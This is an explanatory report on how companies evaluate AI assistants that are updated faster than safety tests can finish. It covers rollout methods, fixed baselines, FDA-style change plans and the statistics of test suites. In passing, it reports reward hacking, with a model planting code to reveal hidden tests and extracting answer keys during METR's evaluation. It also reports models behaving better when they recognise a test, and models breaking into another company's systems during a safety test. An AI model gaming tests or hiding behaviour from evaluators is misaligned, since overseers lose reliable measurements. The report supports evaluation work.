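# Testing AI models that are updated faster than they can be evaluated

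## Why model updates outrun safety tests

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are online services, and the companies that run them keep changing them after launch. Before a new model goes into production, meaning the live service that people use, the company and sometimes outside testers run safety evaluations on it. They check whether the model gives harmful answers, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as its developer intends. Some of these checks finish in an afternoon, but the most informative take weeks or months, so a company that updates its model every few days will have replaced the tested version well before the results arrive.

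To keep up with frequent updates, companies use methods borrowed from ordinary web software. They try a new version on old conversations or on a small share of live traffic, and they monitor it after release. How much these methods improve safety depends on which faults they can detect.

### What changes in a live service

A model update is any change that alters how the live model behaves. The most obvious kind changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-5 Instant under the same name on October 3, 2025, after training it to recognize emotional distress more accurately.

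Model names are generally a poor guide to which version was tested. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and later released a version tuned for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, which 9to5Mac reported under the same name. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised fewer factual mistakes and a more consistent tone between quick and slow answers. A reader of a June safety report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have to check which version it covered.

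Companies can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. One way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. OpenAI did this on January 22, 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Companies can also change default settings, especially how long a model thinks before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened the Extended setting, meant for people who want more careful answers, and did not restore it until February 4. For those 25 days, people using the Extended setting got a model that thought for less time than the one in any earlier test of that setting.

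Developers can also change a model by adding or removing tools. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a side window for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. Adding tools is riskier than removing them, because a model that can read someone's inbox can leak private information and will also read whatever strangers have sent there.

A model's behavior can also change when its developer updates the serving software, which stores a conversation, decides how much of it the model sees at each turn, and chooses which model answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a small change of this kind that went badly in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the software to save work by clearing the model's old reasoning a single time after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the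 software clear that reasoning on every later turn too. The model's weights had not changed, but Claude continued its tasks without the record of why it had started them, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of software tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on April 10.

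### How often it changes

OpenAI's public *ChatGPT release notes* contain 19 entries on 14 dates for October 2026. Many, such as the addition of a payment method in Vietnam, have nothing to do with safety. Four introduce or change a model: GPT-6 on October 7, a new voice model on October 15, a revised GPT-6 Pro on October 16, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. Several others give the models new inputs or tools, including audio files on October 6 and users' iCloud mail and calendars on October 27.

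That count is too low because two October changes are missing from the 19. They appear in OpenAI's separate log for models, which is copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. On October 29 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for users on its free and cheapest plans but didn't change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans, so different groups of users were talking to different versions of "GPT-6" at the same time. On October 30 it released a life-sciences model to approved customers. Together the two logs list six model changes in October, or about one every five days.

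Anthropic launches models somewhat less often. Its *Release notes* list seven model launches between June 9 and October 7, 2026, an average of 20 days apart, with three in the last 16 days of that period. It updates its software much more often. Claude Code was at version 2.1.116 on April 20, and Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* lists version 2.1.335 by December 3. That is 219 version numbers in 227 days. Most of those releases are presumably harmless, but a routine change to this software introduced the fault that made Claude forgetful.

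Evidence suggests that updates between major launches can change a model's abilities as well as its manner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, found that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers can use these techniques without training a new model from scratch, so even an update labeled as minor may bring a real gain in capability.

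### How long the tests take

Automated suites are among the faster kinds of safety test. A program sends prepared prompts to the model, and a grader (an AI model or classifier) labels whether each reply shows a given fault. This is an offline evaluation because no real users take part. Thousands of prompts can run in parallel, so a suite can finish in minutes or hours. But it covers only the cases someone thought to include. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt asking for shorter replies, after several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions on the evaluations it had chosen. Users complained, and Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

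Expert red-teaming takes longer because it has no fixed list of questions. Specialists in fields such as computer security or biology play the attacker. They try an approach, study how the model resists, adjust, and finally check whether what they extracted would work. If an expert has found nothing after three days, the model may be safe, or the expert may not have found the right approach yet. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) describes outside testers who treat weeks as the normal time to study a model before release.

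Test materials can also be expensive. Current models score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish them, and a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, excluding computing time.

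Studies of dangerous assistance are slower still. They test whether a model helps an untrained person do something harmful that they couldn't otherwise manage, and the direct way to do this is to give people the model and watch. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 participants worked in a laboratory from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Some had only the internet, and others also had the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. There were 39 four-hour sessions, so if everyone attended every session, the trial used almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. It's hard to see how to shorten such a trial much, because laboratory procedures can't be rushed and novices need time to fail and start again, which is why the researchers allowed unlimited attempts.

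Uplift studies done on a computer don't need a laboratory, but they still need human participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten participants without a scientific background spent two months on written and multiple-choice biology tasks. A separate group of 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding tasks.

The laboratory trial appeared in February 2026, about six months after its last session. Anthropic alone launched four models between October 2025 and the end of that February. More recent releases have come faster. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in its Work and Codex products on September 22, 2026, followed it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and began selling GPT-6.2 Sol to developers on November 17. The three releases spanned eight weeks, roughly the time the participants spent in the laboratory.

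### When a test finishes without an answer

Long agent tasks, in which a model works alone on a software or research project for hours, raise a different difficulty. METR, a research organization that measures how well models work autonomously, gives models tasks for which it knows how long a skilled human needs. It reports the results as a "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that would take a professional two hours.

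In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way before its wide release. The model kept cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it submitted intermediate work containing concealed code that revealed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

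The estimated time horizon then varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how those attempts were scored. METR's standard method counts them as failures and gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate beyond 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but discards all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures "a robust measurement" of what the model can do.

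Extra weeks of testing might not have helped. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range were already unreliable when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached it. Running the same tasks more times can't fix the shortage of long ones. Somebody has to build new tasks, close the loopholes, and establish how long they take a human.

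METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That is reasonable when the main test fails, though part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight.

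METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that OpenAI had told METR, which suggested the company would notice worse tendencies too. But if a future model seems to misbehave less, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks no traditional pre-release test can distinguish between these, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

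### Less time for harder tests

While the tests have grown harder, the time for them seems to be shrinking. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company caps the number of requests sent through it. They reach the cap quickly and can't run large evaluations in the days they have. Axios doesn't name these testers or say how many there are, so the report doesn't show how common such cases are.

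Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, has publicly attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to evaluators' dependence on AI companies. Companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so an evaluator has to stay on good terms with them and can't easily insist on another month of testing. If he is right, the problem isn't limited to a few rushed launches.

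Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct". Models exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to, as METR later found. They can also more often tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better in the test than they will afterwards. In both cases, dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until the model is in use.

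Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start during training. Models can cause harm before release. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Starting earlier would also give testers more time, but the model they tested would be unfinished and would differ from the released version even more than it does now.

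### Six updates behind

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million conversations a day and receives an update every week. On the day the company releases version 0, it also begins a safety evaluation that takes six weeks. The results arrive on day 42, when version 6 goes live, and describe a model that is six updates old. By then, users have had 420 million conversations, 350 million of them with versions that the evaluation did not test.

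If a service is updated every *u* weeks, the version tested in a *T*-week evaluation is *T*/*u* updates out of date when the evaluation ends. For this assistant, an eight-week laboratory trial would end eight versions behind. If the results took as long to publish as those of the 2025 trial, the tested model would be more than 30 versions old by publication.

Suppose now that version 1 brings three faults.

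- Fault A is common. The share of conversations in which the assistant agrees with a user's mistaken claim rises from 2% to 3%, which adds 100,000 such conversations a day. Excessive agreement of this sort led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.
- Fault B is rare. In 1 of every 100,000 conversations the assistant gives a new kind of harmful reply, so about 100 people a day receive one.
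- Fault C is hidden. The assistant has gained a dangerous capability that ordinary users never draw out but a skilled attacker can. Daily traffic contains no trace of it.

The evaluation that began on day 0 can't find any of these faults, because version 0 didn't have them. If the company runs one evaluation at a time, the next starts on day 42 with version 6 and produces results on day 84, eleven weeks after the faults appeared. By then Fault A has affected 7.7 million additional conversations and Fault B has produced about 7,700 harmful replies. Nobody can estimate the damage from Fault C, because it depends on whether an attacker looked for the fault.

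The company could start a new six-week evaluation with every weekly version. This would cut the delay from eleven weeks to six, but six evaluations would be running at once. It could also hold each version back until its evaluation ended. This would keep faults that the evaluation can detect away from users, but it would delay improvements for just as long. For example, one OpenAI update trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress, and another made GPT-6 less flattering. Users would have waited six more weeks for these changes.

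Fault A appears in thousands of conversations every hour, so waiting six weeks to discover it would make no sense. Most of the faster substitutes for slow evaluation take advantage of this frequency by checking how a new version handles requests that people really send. They have a good chance of catching Fault A, a lower chance of catching Fault B, and very little chance of catching Fault C. Engineers usually begin with regression tests, which check whether an update made something that worked before worse, and then choose among the following methods.

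- In traffic replay, the company has the new model answer stored past conversations and examines the replies; OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation.
- In a shadow deployment, the new model runs on copies of live requests while users see only the old model's answers.
- In a canary release, the company sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and watches for trouble before sending the rest.
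- In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results.
- In a staged rollout, it opens the new version to successively larger or less vetted groups, with a decision between stages and often a soak period, the minimum time that a version must spend at one stage before it goes further.
- In production monitoring, it continuously measures the live model's behavior after release, so that it can order a rollback, a return to an earlier version, when something goes wrong.

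## Deciding how much testing a change needs

A company that updates its assistant every week has to choose which updates get slow evaluations and which get only an automated suite. Asking which earlier test results an edit could make outdated is more useful than going by the edit's size, which is a poor guide to its effect.

### Sorting changes by what they could alter

A test result describes a model under particular conditions, such as its weights, system prompt and tools. When one condition changes, some results stop applying and others still apply. For example, a new email tool affects what can happen when a stranger sends the user a message containing instructions, but not what the model knows about viruses. A company can use this distinction to sort a change in five steps.

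1. List every difference between the new version and the last version that had a full evaluation. Last week's version is the wrong comparison if it had only a light test itself.
2. For each difference, work out whether it could alter what the model is able to do, how it tends to behave, what information reaches it, or what it can act on.
3. Find the earlier results that depended on whatever changed, and repeat those tests.
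4. Before running the quick tests, write down which scores should move. If others move, give the change a fuller test, whatever its label.
5. If nobody can say what a change might alter, treat it like new training.

The table applies this to the common kinds of change. A light test runs only the automated suite, and a full test adds the slow evaluations relevant to the change.

| Change | What it could alter | Reasons for a light test | Reasons for a full test |
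|---|---|---|---|
| New training | Abilities and habits, including some unrelated to its purpose | The training was short and aimed at style, and quick capability scores haven't moved | The training covered a field such as biology or hacking, or a capability score rose unexpectedly |
| Prompt edit | Habits, in every conversation | The weights are the same, and the company can undo the edit quickly | The edit touches refusals or the treatment of vulnerable users |
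| Settings change | How much of its ability the model uses | Earlier tests covered the new setting | The model may now think for longer than in any earlier test |
| New tool | What the model can read and do | The tool only looks up harmless information | The tool can send, buy, delete or run things, or brings in text from strangers |
| Serving change | What the model sees, and which model answers | The old and new software pass the model identical inputs | The change affects conversation history, routing or safety filters |

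A single change can need a light test for one risk and a fuller one for another. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's default thinking time in January 2026, it had little reason to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities, because thinking for less time is unlikely to make a model better at hacking. But the model might make more mistakes or handle delicate conversations less carefully, so OpenAI did need to repeat its tests of everyday behavior.

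### Small edits with large effects

A single sentence in a system prompt is included in all 10 million of the assistant's daily conversations and can influence every word of the replies. In April 2026, Anthropic added a short instruction to Claude Code telling it to be brief, which lowered one evaluation score by 3%.

Large edits can also have small effects. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits. This alters almost every weight in a model but is meant to leave its behavior nearly unchanged.

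Many companies build products on a model that another company runs. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a new model version, a revised prompt template or an updated collection of documents can each change such a product's behavior while its own code stays the same. An engineer who decided what to test by reading only the code changes would miss them.

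Sorting changes by kind is therefore only a first guess, and engineers must be able to revise it based on the quick tests. This is why they make a prediction in the fourth step. If a prompt edit meant to shorten replies also changes a coding score, the engineers have misunderstood what the edit does and should investigate before releasing it.

### OpenAI's cheap and expensive tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a rule for combining quick and slow tests. It covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model reaches High in biology if it gives people with basic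 training meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

OpenAI splits its tests for these thresholds into two kinds. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated and measure a proxy that is easier to test than the capability itself. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. "Deep Dives" are slower and include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and evaluations by outside organizations. OpenAI uses them to check the automated results. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent updates.

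Every model the framework covers goes through the automated suite before release. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a Deep Dive. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as new features or forms of access that mean earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Giving a model a powerful tool can therefore require new tests even if its weights stay the same. The framework covers smaller updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Models that OpenAI fine-tunes, quantizes or distills (trains to imitate a larger model) from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there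 is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

The rule for small updates is partly circular. An unexpected gain can be discovered only by testing the update, but the framework requires the test only once the gain has brought the update under its rules. OpenAI may well run quick tests on every update anyway. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, describes "light touch" evaluations that the release of an updated model may trigger, but it says only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run them. A firmer rule would require at least the automated suite for every change to the weights.

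OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current version. It was still linking to the April 2025 version on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. The additions it has described since then mostly concern training. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

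### What a low score allows

A low score is the safe result in a test for a dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's rule, if a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further action is needed, so a test that takes few resources can be enough for release.

The evidence is weaker than that permission suggests. OpenAI tries to draw out everything a model can do by testing the highest-capability settings, using versions that rarely refuse, and adding the best supporting software available. Even so, it treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A low score shows that the testers didn't draw out the capability, but an attacker with more time or a new technique still might.

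*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that automated tests are meant to find an upper bound on what a model can do. It proposes adding a safety buffer to the score, a cautious estimate of how much the model would improve with better testing methods. Suppose the indicative threshold on an automated biology test is 60% and a new version scores 52%. If experts who spent weeks on earlier models usually raised their scores by 10 points, the company should assume the new version could score 62% and order a Deep Dive.

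The 2025 framework mentions no such buffer. The 2026 companion document partly answers the objection, since OpenAI now refers to "appropriate safety margins" and reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But OpenAI doesn't give the size of the margins, so outsiders can't check whether a particular low score was low enough.

A proxy can also stop tracking the danger it is meant to measure. Suppose a Deep Dive on version 0 showed that models scoring below 60% on written biology questions were of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Later training might make the model much better at practical troubleshooting without improving its written answers. The score would stay at 52% while the danger grew, and only another Deep Dive would reveal the change. Fault C, the hidden capability in the invented assistant, could go undetected this way.

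The other two faults, agreeing with mistaken claims and giving a harmful reply to 100 people a day, fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so a company needs separate tests for them.

### Small losses that add up

Most light tests compare a new version with the one it replaces and allow a small loss, because scores vary by chance and a strict rule would block harmless updates. If the limit is 1% and every weekly update loses the full 1%, each update passes, but the score after *n* updates is 0.99ⁿ of the original. That is 77% after half a year and 59% after a year.

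Not every update makes a model worse, and many losses would cancel out. But a company that keeps choosing the version users like best may move the same safety score in the same direction each time, for instance because users tend to like agreement. Suppose Fault A had developed gradually, with the share of conversations in which the assistant agrees with a mistaken claim rising by 0.04 percentage points a week. A test that allows a rise of 0.1 points over the previous version would pass every update, even though the share would rise from 2% to 3% in 25 weeks.

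The remedy is to compare every new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. If the company allowed the same 0.1 points but measured them from version 0, the third update would fail, at 2.12%. A fixed baseline also makes slow losses easier to detect. On a test of 1,000 prompts, chance moves a score near 90% by about one percentage point, enough to hide a 1% weekly loss. A comparison with version 0 is just as noisy, but the total loss since version 0 grows with every bad update.

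Engineers should keep the baseline model, version 0, with its system prompt and settings, and run it again beside the new version. Its old score is not enough, because the prompts or the grader may have changed. They should move the baseline only after a full evaluation, and only to a version that is at least as good. Otherwise the allowance starts again from a lower level and the decline continues, though more slowly.

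Drug researchers have the same problem, which statisticians call biocreep, with non-inferiority trials. These trials test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose 50% of patients recover on a placebo and 70% on drug A, and the margin is 5 points. Leaving chance aside, drug B is acceptable at 65% because the trial compares it with A. Drug C is then acceptable at 60% against B, drug D at 55% against C, and drug E at 50% against D, even though drug E is no better than the placebo.

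One protection is to compare each new drug with the best proven treatment and require it to keep a fixed part, often half, of that treatment's advantage over a placebo. Drug A's advantage is 20 points, so a new drug would need a recovery rate of at least 60%, and D and E would fail. This is easier for software companies, because they can run version 0 again if they have kept it. Drug researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they must assume that drug A still works as well as it did in its original trials.

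### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves every few months would need constant resubmission. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's current guidance on such plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

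A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, including the results each change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In the FDA's January 2025 webinar on the guidance, officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster, as long as the system still finds enough of the real lesions and doesn't raise too many false alarms. The manufacturer retrains the software, which becomes 20% faster and performs as well as the original by the plan's statistical test. The manufacturer can then release the new version and only has to document the change. It would need a new submission to sell a version for use with a different dose of the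 imaging drug, because the plan didn't include that change.

The FDA's approach also guards against cumulative drift. Its nonbinding guidance recommends that the manufacturer assess each planned change by comparing the changed device with the unchanged one, and also consider the combined effect of all the changes. If another company seeks approval on the grounds that its device is equivalent to this one, it must compare its device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This rule prevents a chain of slightly worse devices, like the chain of drugs from A to E.

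A company could write a similar plan for a general-purpose assistant. The plan might let engineers edit the tone of replies, shorten thinking time or replace serving software, provided that the rate of agreement with mistaken claims stays below 2.1% and no listed safety score falls more than 3% below version 0's. Version 1 would fail these checks because of Fault A. The checks would probably miss Fault B, since 10,000 ordinary prompts would produce an average of only 0.1 such replies. They would also miss Fault C unless the plan listed that capability.

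The imaging system is easier to plan for because it has one job and a few measures of success. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in a plan only a limited number of specific, testable changes, and all must stay within the device's intended use. People use a general assistant for tax questions, programming and grief, so "intended use" rules out very little. New training is also hard to describe in advance, because its side effects are what testers most want to discover. The approach therefore suits changes to settings, serving software and narrow parts of prompts much better than new weights or powerful tools.

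A device manufacturer generally must make a new submission to its regulator to alter its plan, but a company that writes its own plan can relax a limit on the day an update fails to meet it. To get the same protection, the company would have to give someone outside the product team the power to refuse such changes.

The FDA hasn't settled how to treat generative AI, which produces text or images, even within medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. It sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach but asks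 for refinements. The same two factors would help an AI company decide how broad a plan to allow. For example, the company can allow broader changes to an assistant that drafts emails for the user to check than to one that sends them itself.

### Changes that nobody releases

All these methods begin when someone proposes an update. But an assistant's behavior can also change without engineers doing anything, and then there is no release to trigger a test.

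Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, where the notes work much like additions to the system prompt. Testers usually start with an empty memory, but a user who has spent six months telling the assistant about a conspiracy theory may get quite different answers from the same version of the model. The document collections that a model searches also change whenever someone adds a page.

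A company can't test every user's memory, but it can test the memory feature by running the same suite with an empty memory, with an invented user's notes from one month, and with notes from a year, including some that repeat false beliefs or claim special permissions. If the model agrees with 2% of mistaken claims with an empty memory and 6% with a year of notes, the problem will grow as users stay longer, even if the company never updates the model again.

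Learning during deployment, also called continual learning, would be harder to handle because the model's weights change as it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary programming assistant that learns from the suggestions users accept or reject. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have good reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns to refuse less often, though nobody attacked it or decided to change its rules. A company can delete a harmful note from a model's memory, but it has no reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from the weights.

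This argument is about a possible future and isn't based on measurements. In January 2026 the initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off. It proposes "drift bounds", which would automatically trigger a new evaluation when a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested. Nobody has yet found a good general measure of that distance. A count of changed weights would have the same weakness as the size of an edit, so the limit would have to depend on behavior, for example the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts run daily.

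A model that learns from its test conversations can also change during testing, and may get better at passing tests without becoming safer. Engineers can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. They could go further and let only a copy learn, then put that copy into production once a week after it passes the usual tests. Users would wait up to a week for their corrections to take effect, but the company would again have a numbered version to test and an earlier one to return to.

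Medical regulation already allows something similar. The December 2024 text of the FDA's guidance, as transcribed by Innolitics (2024), allows plans that cover both automatic and manual updates. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should still describe the permitted changes beforehand and set the results they must achieve. A manufacturer can do this for an imaging system that learns to find lesions faster, but it is much harder for an assistant that might learn anything its users teach it.

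## Building a short test suite for every update

Every update should go through an automated test suite, even one that seems minor. The suite has to finish within hours, or engineers will start skipping it. Its value depends on which behaviors its prompts cover and whether there are enough prompts to distinguish a real drop in performance from random variation.

### What to put in it

Most of the suite should be regression tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes these from capability tests, which contain tasks the model still mostly fails. A model should pass nearly all its regression tests, so a falling score means something has broken. Once a model reliably passes a capability test, engineers can move that test into the regression suite.

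Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early in development, when changes tend to have large effects, but a mature product needs more. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases for a suite that runs on every change.

The tests should also cover opposite mistakes. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Otherwise a model that searched for everything would have scored perfectly. Likewise, a model can pass a safety suite of only dangerous requests by refusing everything, so the suite also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

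Code can grade answers that are exactly right or wrong, and an AI grader can label the rest, but people still need to read some of the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such problems and gave the model less restrictive supporting software, its score rose to 95%.

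Engineers should run the suite in every reasoning setting that users can choose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether they would take resources or powers they didn't need. When the models reasoned before answering, a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful scored only 1.2 points below a copy trained on correct advice, a gap that chance could explain. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. Kaplan created this fault deliberately, and a large commercial model may behave differently, but a second run with reasoning off takes little extra effort.

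### Giving both versions the same questions

Suppose the old version answers 70% of a 500-question test correctly and the new version 67%. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.67 × 0.33/500) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points.

The fall is about one standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

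Engineers can work out beforehand how large a test they need. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The sample-size formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,800 questions per version.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions.

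This assumes that each version answers its own random sample of questions. If both answer the same questions, neither can get an easier test by luck. Suppose that, of 1,000 shared questions, both versions get 635 right and 265 wrong, only the old version gets 65 right, and only the new version gets 35 right. The scores are again 70% and 67%, but only the 100 questions on which the versions disagree provide evidence of a difference. Equally good versions would split those about 50–50, with a standard error of 5 questions, so a 65–35 split is three standard errors from even. If engineers treated the same scores as coming from separate samples, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. McNemar's test is the standard test for such paired results, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applies it to language models.

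For paired questions, the middle term of the formula becomes *d* − 0.03², where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing roughly halves the variance on many tests. Successive versions of one model probably disagree less often than unrelated models do, so pairing should reduce the variance more for them.

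| Questions needed to detect a fall from 70% to 67% | Testing one measure | Testing 20 measures, with a stricter threshold for each |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each version | 3,800 per version | 7,200 per version |
| Same questions, typical pair of models | 1,800 | 3,500 |
| Same questions, versions disagree on 10% | 860 | 1,600 |

Engineers can also average several answers to each question. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that a difference between two models must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. But repeated answers and rewordings don't count as new questions. Miller found that ignoring the links between related questions on one reading test made the standard error look a third of its true size.

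Test machines and run-to-run variation also add noise to scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on one benchmark between the test machines with the most and the fewest resources. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that scores on a coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Engineers should therefore run both versions together on identical machines, and sometimes compare the old version with itself. If that comparison often shows a difference, something is wrong with the test.

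### Testing many things at once

A suite that checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of updates (1 − 0.95²⁰). With weekly updates, that is 33 weeks a year, and engineers will learn to ignore the warnings.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so each measure must meet 0.25%. As the table shows, this nearly doubles the number of questions needed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers two less strict corrections. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but relaxes the threshold step by step after the strongest result. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which suits a list of warnings that engineers will investigate anyway.

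Even the corrected suite can run quickly. Twenty measures with 1,600 questions each, run on two versions, require 64,000 replies. If the company generates 500 at a time and each takes 30 seconds, the run takes just over an hour. Long agent tasks take more time, so the suite can include only a few.

Combining the measures into one score would avoid the false alarms, but it can hide real damage. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small open model, Qwen 2.5, and tested it on three sets of 30 tasks. Passes rose from 4 to 22 on extracting information in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. The total fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90.

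### Removing one change at a time

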